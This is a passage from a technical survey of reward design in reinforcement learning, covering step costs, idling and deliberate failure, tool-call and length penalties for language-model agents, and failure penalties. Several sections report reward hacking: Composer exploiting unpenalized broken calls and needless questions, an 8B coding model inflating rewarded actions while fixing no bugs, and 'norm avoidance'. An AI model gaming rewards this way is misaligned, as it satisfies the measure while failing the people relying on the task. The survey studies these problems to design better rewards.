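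The agent probably avoided the inaction trap because it couldn't quit. Failed ALFWorld episodes ran for the full 50 steps, and an agent that repeated one impossible action throughout would incur 49 penalties, which together would outweigh the reward for a success. Early in training, the penalized agent succeeded in 11% of episodes and repeated about 30 observations in each, for an average return of roughly −0.64. Quitting would have been better if it had given a return of 0.

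The penalty also depends on ALFWorld's fixed messages. A coding agent could avoid it by running a command that prints the time, because the output would always be new. An agent monitoring a long computation would be penalized for each unchanged status report, even if waiting was correct. Dupty and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact words where observations vary, but this would not help the agent that has to wait.

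### Whether to penalize inaction

The ALFWorld result shows that a designer can penalize unproductive steps if the agent can't stop without a penalty. *RLVP*'s warning applies when quitting avoids the penalty. Its experiments don't test a penalty on quitting itself, so they don't support ruling out every penalty for failing to act.

Composer's behaviour is evidence for penalizing some omissions. Composer benefited from making broken calls and asking needless questions because neither was penalized, and Cursor had to remove that advantage. Other designers penalize inaction directly. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) subtracts 0.1 if the model's first turn contains no tool call. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, penalizes ending invalidly after a tool error.

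A general penalty for not finishing has less effect under GRPO than it does for the robot. If success earns 1 and every failure loses F, each attempt in a group of failures receives −F. Their rewards are still equal, so the model learns nothing from them. To discourage quitting in such a group, the penalty has to be larger for an agent that quit than for one that tried and failed.

An inactivity penalty requires a test for inactivity, and an agent may pass it with useless activity, as robots do when they pace. In another *RLVP* experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received credit for running tests and editing code, plus penalties for careless edits. Its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode under the outcome reward alone to 6.5 and 11.4 in two runs, but it solved essentially none of the bugs. *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a student project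 by Wheeler and Lofwall, trained a small program to choose the next action for a fixed coding model. With a reward for intermediate steps, test runs made up 31% of the program's actions, and it solved none of the held-out problems. With a reward that accounted for costs, test runs made up only 8%.

Penalizing an agent for skipping an action is easiest to defend when the designer knows the action is necessary and can check that the agent did it properly. A required first tool call is easy to check, but requiring one makes sense only if every task needs a tool. Otherwise the penalty encourages pointless calls.

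### Fewer tool calls

*ASTRA* shows how rewards can produce both too many calls and too few. Each training task contains several sub-tasks. Recall is the share of sub-tasks that the agent solves, and precision is the number solved divided by the number of tool calls. When the reward was recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When it was precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply and training collapsed later. A combined reward, known as F1, kept training stable. With s sub-tasks solved out of n, using m calls, it simplifies to

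$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{n+m}$$

For a task with four sub-tasks, the three rewards compare as follows.

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls, none solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 call, one solved | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 calls, all solved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 calls, all solved | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

If the reward is precision, an agent can get the maximum by solving one easy sub-task and stopping. Extra calls lower an F1 reward, but never below zero, so an agent gains nothing by giving up at the start.

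Chen and colleagues also reduce the reward for success instead of subtracting a separate cost. Their method multiplies each attempt's reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m - m_{\min})}$$

where d is the share of the group's attempts that failed, m is the number of calls, m_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β here sets how quickly extra calls reduce the reward. If 14 of 16 attempts fail, a correct answer keeps at least 87.5% of its reward however many calls it took. If only four fail, it may keep as little as 25%. The method also makes at least two attempts in each group work without tools, to show whether the task needs them.

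Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% across three models and improved average performance by 7% to 10%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 on questions that needed facts but rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99, on mathematics problems. The method also changes how much the model learns from each token, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

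Researchers disagree about an earlier method, OTC, which penalizes tool calls without adjusting for difficulty. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as reducing redundant calls without lowering accuracy. When *AdaTIR* (2026) tested its own version of OTC, accuracy fell, in one case by 14.2%. *AdaTIR*'s difficulty-based method used 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and scored 6.6 points higher, or about two of the 30 problems. OTC's code was not public, and the comparison allowed only one call per problem, so it doesn't establish how the original performs.

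OTC also measures efficiency against the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) notes that this standard shifts as the model changes. One lucky guess without tools would lower the reward for every attempt in which the model checked its answer. A fixed allowance avoids this problem when the designer knows how many calls a task needs. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) lets an agent make six calls on a task that needs four before any penalty applies, and *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) allows one more turn than the number of required tools.

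Rewarding tool use can also increase harmful calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image tool. The model made more calls that corrected its mistakes, but also more that caused errors it would otherwise have avoided.

### Shorter reasoning

Token penalties can save much more, but they can also destroy a model's ability to reason. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.3 times the fraction of an 8,192-token limit that the model used. The table compares this model with two others on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

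| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Length penalty, 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Length penalty, 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |
| Adaptive bonus for short correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

On AIME 2025, a harder test, the length penalty eventually reduced accuracy from 30% to zero. Continued training also lowered the reward it was meant to increase. Putting the MATH-500 averages into the reward formula gives about 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 after 1,200. This suggests that the learning algorithm caused much of the damage.

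Lee and colleagues blame the way GRPO scales rewards. GRPO takes each attempt's reward minus the group's average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two wrong attempts, the shorter one scores +1 and the longer one −1, whether they differ by five tokens or 5,000. Reducing the length penalty doesn't change these scores, because the division cancels the penalty's size.

Their further tests of this explanation are harder to interpret. The formula they print for those runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what they assume in their theory. One of two runs with no length penalty on wrong answers also collapsed.

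Their adaptive method gives a bonus for brevity only when an answer is correct, and reduces the bonus if accuracy falls. The trained model used 62% fewer tokens than the original with almost the same accuracy, although accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training for accuracy alone had already reduced tokens by 26%, so the bonus accounts for only part of the saving.

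Other developers have changed the scaling. Cursor doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because that greatly magnifies small differences when every attempt is equally correct. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, scales rewards across the whole batch and cuts off answers that exceed a limit. Combined with other training changes, this shortened outputs by over 70% and gave better accuracy than earlier length-penalty methods. *DLER* attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimization, which fits the calculation above.

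Cursor also makes each additional unit of effort cheaper than the last. Its penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curve. The next unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, it costs 1 at the start, 0.5 after three units and 0.1 after 99. Long tasks therefore incur a much smaller penalty than they would at the starting rate. Cursor reports that Composer learned to save time by making several tool calls in parallel. But the first steps cost the most, so the curve alone doesn't stop an agent from giving up immediately.

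### When giving up is right

*StopLoss* (2026) trains coding agents to predict failure and stop attempts that are not worth continuing. This saves computing time but can also end attempts that would have succeeded, so the paper reports both the resources saved and how many of these successes are lost. Any test of a step cost could also measure lost successes by letting a sample of stopped agents continue.

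For a single question, the scoring rule can set the confidence below which a model should abstain. If "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering has a positive expected score only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. The rule works only if the model can judge its own confidence and act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more often as its confidence fell, but when it was given no threshold, it became more likely to abstain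 than answer only when its confidence was below about 39%.

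## Reward designs that discourage idling without rewarding failure

A per-step cost rewards failure because a crash stops the costs. The most direct fix is to penalize the robot for the steps it skips by failing. If it hits a chair on step t, it loses c(T − t), the cost of all the steps left before the time limit, as well as the usual collision penalty D. It receives no extra penalty for reaching the door.

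### Charging failures for unused time

With this penalty, every failed episode loses a total of cT for time, whether the robot crashes on step 2 or idles to the end. Adding the constant cT to every return makes the effect easier to see and doesn't change which policy is best.

| Ending | Return with the charge | After adding cT |
|---|---|---|
| Door on step t | G − ct | G + c(T − t) |
| Collision on step t | −D − cT | −D |
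| Time runs out | −cT | 0 |

The last column describes a reward function with no per-step cost, in which reaching the door earns an extra c for each remaining step. Penalizing failures for unused steps and rewarding early arrival therefore rank all policies in the same order. Learning still differs, because before the robot first reaches the door, only the version with step costs steers it towards actions it hasn't tried.

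With a goal reward of 1 and a collision penalty of 100, the charge changes the robot's returns as follows.

| Behaviour | Ordinary per-step cost | Failures charged for unused time |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | −200c | −200c |
| Careful route | −1.02 − 40c | −1.02 − 43.2c |
| Fast route | −9.1 − 10c | −9.1 − 29c |
| Deliberate crash | −100 − 2c | −100 − 200c |

A deliberate crash is now 100 worse than idling at every value of c. The careful route is best for costs between about 0.0065 and 0.569, compared with 0.0064 to 0.269 before. The upper end rises because the fast route's extra collisions no longer save any time.

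Above 0.569, the robot still takes the fast route and hits five times as many chairs. But this charge, unlike an ordinary per-step cost, limits how reckless the robot can become. When c is very large, the robot in effect maximises its success rate multiplied by the number of steps left when it arrives. The careful route scores 0.98 × 160 on this measure, so a 10-step route can beat it only with a success rate above 82.5%.

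Beginners need a higher cost than before. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time on the 40-step route tries only if c is above 1.45, compared with 0.436 under the ordinary cost, because its frequent crashes no longer cut the costs short. But any cost above that threshold now makes it try. Even a robot that succeeds 10% of the time will try once c exceeds about 5.6, though no ordinary per-step cost could make it do so. Such costs would make a skilled robot hurry, so the designer must still lower c during training.

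The charge also works for a language-model agent that can quit. With a limit of 50 turns, quitting at once now returns −50c, while the 30-turn attempt that succeeds 20% of the time returns 0.2 − 46c, so trying is better whatever the per-step cost c. But the charge also removes the agent's incentive to abandon a hopeless task, even though stopping would save computing time.

With discounting, the extra charge on the failing step has to match the discounted value of the costs that the robot avoids:

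$$c\gamma\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a step cost of c = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash on step 2 of 200 incurs an extra penalty of 8.55, compared with 19.8 without discounting. The equivalent goal bonus has the same formula, and without a time limit it becomes a constant, cγ/(1 − γ) = 9.9. The scheme then ranks policies exactly as if the designer had removed the step cost and raised the goal reward from 10 to 19.9.

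Penalizing failures but not arrivals at the goal changes the task, unlike potential-based shaping. As Müller and Kudenko point out, shaping can't create an incentive to end at the goal instead of somewhere else, so that incentive has to come from the original reward. Here the failure penalty provides it, so the designer has to know which endings are failures. Because the penalty depends on when the agent fails, the agent should also be able to observe the current time step. Otherwise, the same crash will seem to bring a different penalty each time.

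### Learning what an ending is worth

In imitation learning, the designer doesn't write the reward, so there is no fixed c to charge. Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the algorithm learn a reward for the time after the end. They add an absorbing state to both the expert's demonstrations and the agent's episodes, marked by an extra input that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The network that compares the agent with the expert then judges this state like any other. If r_a is the reward it gives there, the last step of an episode is worth

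$$r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_a$$

Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they used this formula directly, so they let the agent learn the value of the absorbing state step by step.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 human demonstrations given in virtual reality. The agent failed completely with the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings, but it soon imitated the demonstrators with the learned absorbing state.

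A weakness of this design is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, that state's reward, r_a, has 99 times the weight of the reward for the last step, where hitting a chair differs from reaching the door. If experts always end their episodes by succeeding, the agent can learn that any ending is good.

Jena and colleagues tested this on their five grid tasks. They also proposed a "neutral" reward, log x − log(1 − x), where x is again the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. It is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest.

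| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The 26% success rate in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random. The absorbing-state method did worse than the plain negative reward in every task except Empty. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of that method, with a different learning algorithm from the original, so some of the gap may come from the implementation.

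Their argument for the neutral reward assumes a perfect judge that gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating between wrong and right actions earns

$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

This is negative for every γ, so the agent no longer gains by repeating the loop that made delay attractive under a positive reward. Ending in the wrong place is also worse than finishing, because the last action receives a reward of −R instead of R.

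The argument applies to an agent that can already copy the expert. A beginner that earns −R at every step still does best by ending the episode as early as possible, which is the objection Kostrikov and colleagues raised to the same formula. The disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. Jena and colleagues supplied 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each, so their agents could soon earn positive rewards. A walking robot may fall many times before it earns any.

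### Clipping the reward at zero

A designer can also prevent death-seeking by keeping the total reward for each step from going negative. legged_gym, an open-source codebase for training walking robots in simulation, has an option that adds up all the reward terms for a step and replaces a negative sum with zero. According to a comment in the code, this avoids problems with early termination. If every step's reward is at least zero, the robot can't increase its total reward by falling over to end the episode early.

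Clipping negative total rewards to zero discards information, though. Suppose an agent early in training earns 0.1 for following the commanded speed and loses 0.5 for jerky motion. If it moves more smoothly and cuts the penalty to 0.2, its total improves from −0.4 to −0.1, but the clipped reward is zero both times. The algorithm can't learn from the improvement until the total becomes positive, so clipping works best when the positive terms are large enough to outweigh the penalties early in training.

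Clipping negative step rewards to zero can change the best policy. Suppose a robot earns 0.7 per step for ten steps and has to make ten jerky movements, each with a penalty of 0.5. If it makes one per step, its total reward is 2. If it makes all ten in a single step, clipping raises that step's reward from -4.3 to 0, and the robot keeps 6.3 from the other nine. Without clipping, the total is 2 either way.

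In the room with the chairs, clipping would cancel the per-step cost. Ordinary steps have no positive reward term, so each −0.1 becomes 0 and the agent again loses nothing by idling. The designer would also have to apply the collision penalty after clipping, or clipping would remove it too. Clipping therefore suits tasks like walking, in which a robot receives positive reward at each step, better than tasks that reward only arrival.

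### Finding a large enough failure penalty

The designer can also leave the step cost alone and raise the crash penalty, D, until crashing is never worth the time it saves. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a large enough finite penalty does this under mild conditions, but the penalty may need to be surprisingly large. In one of the paper's examples, it has to be 111, about a hundred times the ordinary reward, before the agent acts safely from every state.

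A formula for a sufficient penalty comes from Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They treat failure as a state that costs C at every step forever, so its discounted value is −C/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent that has lost control fails within H steps, they prove that the best policy avoids failure whenever it can, provided that

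$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

If every step costs c, this condition reduces to C > c, so being dead has to cost slightly more per step than being alive. Rewards for progress raise the required C, because a robot may still collect them before an unavoidable crash. With rewards from −0.1 to 0.4, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed about 0.153, which makes a failure worth about −15.3.

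Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that updates C from the rewards it has seen and uses a learned model to look ten steps ahead. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, and removed any alive bonus so that the reward didn't already discourage falling. The robots earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than under the other methods. The proof assumes that each action has a predictable result.

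For tasks with random results, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose what they call the Minmax penalty. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe terminal state, whatever the other rewards are. The reward for such an ending should be just below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{L}{K}\right\}$$

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. L, which the paper calls the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any state. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when the result of each action is certain and approaches 0 as outcomes become random. A task therefore needs a larger penalty if episodes can last longer or if the agent has less control.

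The simplest example has a per-step cost of 1. From the start, the agent can fail in one step or reach the goal in two. If the penalty for the failing step is also 1, the agent does better by failing. It prefers the goal only when that penalty exceeds 2, which is exactly the threshold the formula gives.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues then make the moves unreliable. With probability p, the first move has the opposite result, and each attempt at the second move leaves the agent where it is. At p = 0.25, L is 2 and K is 0.5, so the formula gives a penalty of 4. But the agent prefers the safer action at any penalty above 2.33. They also state that any penalty smaller than the formula's leads to an unsafe policy, which this example contradicts. The formula is better understood as a safe upper estimate of the smallest penalty that works.

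An agent can't easily measure L and K, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's experience. It tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for an unsafe ending. This sets K to 1. The penalty still grows in random environments, because each accidental failure lowers the estimated values, which widens the gap.

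The first test used a small grid with lava, a reward of 1 at the goal, and a cost of 0.1 per step. With small fixed penalties, agents ended episodes early by entering the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced these two problems well, and it grew when the researchers made the agent's moves less reliable.

They then trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, with any collision ending the episode. Ordinary training and two methods with safety constraints all led to short, risky episodes that often ended in a collision. With the Minmax penalty, the robot failed far less often but earned lower returns, partly because it took longer detours. When hitting a hazard did not end the episode, the robot trained with the penalty still had fewer violations but struggled to earn rewards.

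A large penalty for failure prevents death-seeking but encourages idling. The proof considers only policies that are certain to finish, which excludes the idle policy because its total step cost would be infinite. A time limit makes that total finite, so idling can be the best policy. In the room with a 200-step limit and c = 0.048, a cost well inside the careful range, this happens once the penalty D exceeds 433. The agent then does best by staying at the wall to avoid the chairs, as it did before the designer added any step cost.

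### Ranking success above speed

All these repairs still combine success, failure and time into one number. The designer can instead use the ranking that Kolobov and colleagues propose for dead ends, which here compares policies by their chance of reaching the door and uses time only to break ties. In the room, the careful route ranks first whatever the value of c, because it reaches the door 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the fast route and 0% for idling or crashing.

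Kolobov and colleagues compute such a policy for an agent that knows how its actions work. Their method first finds the highest achievable probability of success from each state and discards every action that would lower it. It then minimises cost over the remaining actions, counting only the runs that succeed.

If there is no time limit, a robot that waits at the wall for one step keeps its full 98% chance of success, because it can always set out later. Maximising the chance of success alone therefore doesn't rule out waiting forever. The second stage does, because endless waiting has infinite cost. At that stage, the step cost discourages idling but can't justify taking a risk.

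If the door is locked, idling and crashing both have a success rate of zero, so Kolobov and colleagues' criterion treats them as equal. A designer who cares about the chairs would need to rank by success first, then by fewer collisions, then by speed.

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object that under a strict ranking, any gain in safety, however small, justifies any delay. In their example, a person can swim across a river above a waterfall or walk to a distant bridge. The danger becomes tiny if the person walks far enough upstream before swimming, but a strict ranking still requires walking 10,000 metres to the bridge. In the room, a route that succeeded 98.1% of the time but took 199 steps would rank above the careful one.

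Their alternative gives an episode with total cost n the score

$$u(n) + K_g\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}]$$

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays within fixed limits, so even an infinite delay lowers the score by only a limited amount. If the goal bonus K_g is larger than the range of u, any episode that reaches the goal scores higher than any that doesn't. If that range is 1, a policy with success probability p′ can beat one with a higher probability p only if p′/p is greater than K_g/(1 + K_g). With K_g = 11.25, the room's fast route can't beat the careful one, however much time it saves. The designer can choose K_g without knowing how long the routes are.

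Freire and Delgado tested the method on a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long, using u(n) = e^(−0.1n) and K_g = 1. The bridge route takes 201 steps and always succeeds. In all three versions of the river, the chosen policy succeeded more than 96% of the time.

This u equals 0.905ⁿ, the same as a goal reward discounted at γ = 0.905. It therefore favours an uncertain arrival time over a certain one with the same average, although it has been described as risk-averse. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about delays would need a different function.

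The best action also depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated. Under this u, the first ten steps lower the score by 0.63, but ten more after step 40 lower it by only 0.01, so a robot that is already late gains little by finishing sooner. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* describes this dependence on the past as undesirable. The agent has to keep track of its total cost, which makes the problem larger.

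### Setting a limit on failure

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable failure rate and the algorithm finds the penalty. If the designer asks for the quickest crossing that succeeds at least 95% of the time, the best policy randomly picks the fast route in 37.5% of episodes and the careful one in the rest. This policy succeeds exactly 95% of the time and takes an average of 28.75 steps.

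Algorithms for such problems usually attach an adjustable penalty, the multiplier λ, to each constraint. λ rises while the agent violates the constraint and falls while the agent satisfies it. Here it settles where one failure counts as much as 375 steps, the same ratio at which the robot switched routes under a fixed cost of 0.269. The designer still has to trade time against risk, but does so by choosing a success rate.

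Choosing how often an agent must meet each requirement is easier than choosing a set of penalties. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time, and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, testing seven sizes for each requirement. With two of the requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well, but with all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

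Constraints led to another form of idling. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, the agent satisfied all of them but failed the task entirely. It settled on a trivial behaviour, and moving on from it would have meant violating some constraints for a while. They solved this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Learning was faster still when the multiplier for this constraint also raised the weight of the ordinary reward for progress.

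If a constraint is impossible to satisfy, its multiplier can keep growing until learning collapses. This happened when Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground. Scaling all the multipliers to add up to a fixed total prevented the collapse. In the room example, a required success rate of 99% would also be impossible, because the best route succeeds only 98% of the time.

The multiplier also penalises each step where the unwanted behaviour occurs. A crash that ends the episode ends those penalties too, so death-seeking can return while the multipliers are high. The success constraint counteracts this because a crashed episode counts as a failure.

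### Ranking violations above reward

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, develops agents that put following norms ahead of earning reward. A separate program weighs arguments from parties such as the user and the manufacturer to decide whether a norm applies in the current situation.

This order can lead back to idling. If "don't hit a chair" ranks first, the idle robot never violates it, while the careful one does in 2% of its episodes, so the robot stays by the wall. To prevent this, inactivity has to count as a violation too. In the thesis's examples, one norm forbids speeding and another forbids stopping on the road, so a car can't satisfy both by parking there. Because arguments can defeat a norm, a designer could also excuse a stop at a red light, which a simple speed test would penalise.

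The exceptions create a loophole, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent can bring about circumstances where a norm no longer applies, then do what the norm would have forbidden. Alcaraz, in the thesis, compares this to reward hacking and proposes ways to reduce it.

A strict ranking of aims is also impractical for a learning agent, because its estimates for two actions almost never tie exactly and the lower aims may never affect its choice. The designer can treat small differences as ties, for example by ignoring gaps of less than one percentage point in the chance of success. This also stops the agent from accepting huge delays for tiny gains, but it again lets the agent take slightly more risk to save time.

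### Step costs in temporal-logic tasks

Ranking is especially useful when the designer has written the task as a rule in temporal logic. Suppose the robot must "eventually reach the door and never hit a chair". If an episode earns 1 for satisfying the rule and 0 otherwise, without discounting, a policy's average return is its probability of satisfying the rule. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) applies the same idea to costs, assigning 0 to each step and −1 to reaching the goal, so the policy with the lowest expected cost is the one most likely to reach the goal.

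This reward gives the robot no reason to hurry, so a designer might add a small per-step cost, c. The average return is then the probability of satisfying the rule minus c times the average number of steps.

| Behaviour | Probability of satisfying the rule | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 98% | 0.98 − 40c |
| Fast route | 90% | 0.9 − 10c |
| Deliberate crash | 0% | −2c |
| Idle | 0% | −200c |

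Above a cost of 0.0027, the best policy satisfies the rule 90% of the time instead of 98%. Above 0.1125, it breaks the rule on purpose in every episode. These limits are far lower than the earlier ones because breaking the rule now forfeits 1 point rather than 101.

No positive per-step cost is small enough for every task. If a 100-step route always satisfies the rule and a 10-step shortcut does so 99.9% of the time, a cost of 0.000012 per step gives the shortcut the higher expected return. For a particular task with a fixed time limit and a finite number of states and actions, some small cost will leave the highest achievable probability of satisfying the rule unchanged, but to find that cost the designer has to know how close the alternatives' probabilities are.

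Ranking avoids the problem because it compares time only between policies that are equally likely to satisfy the rule. Any positive c puts those policies in the same order, so its size no longer matters. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) extends this approach to temporal-logic tasks with several ranked costs. Some costs add up over the route, as time does, while others depend only on the worst single step. A designer could use a worst-step cost for how close the robot comes to a chair. Ending the episode sooner lowers that cost only if it prevents the robot from coming even closer.

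The top rule still has to include reaching the door, because if it only forbade collisions, idling would rank first.
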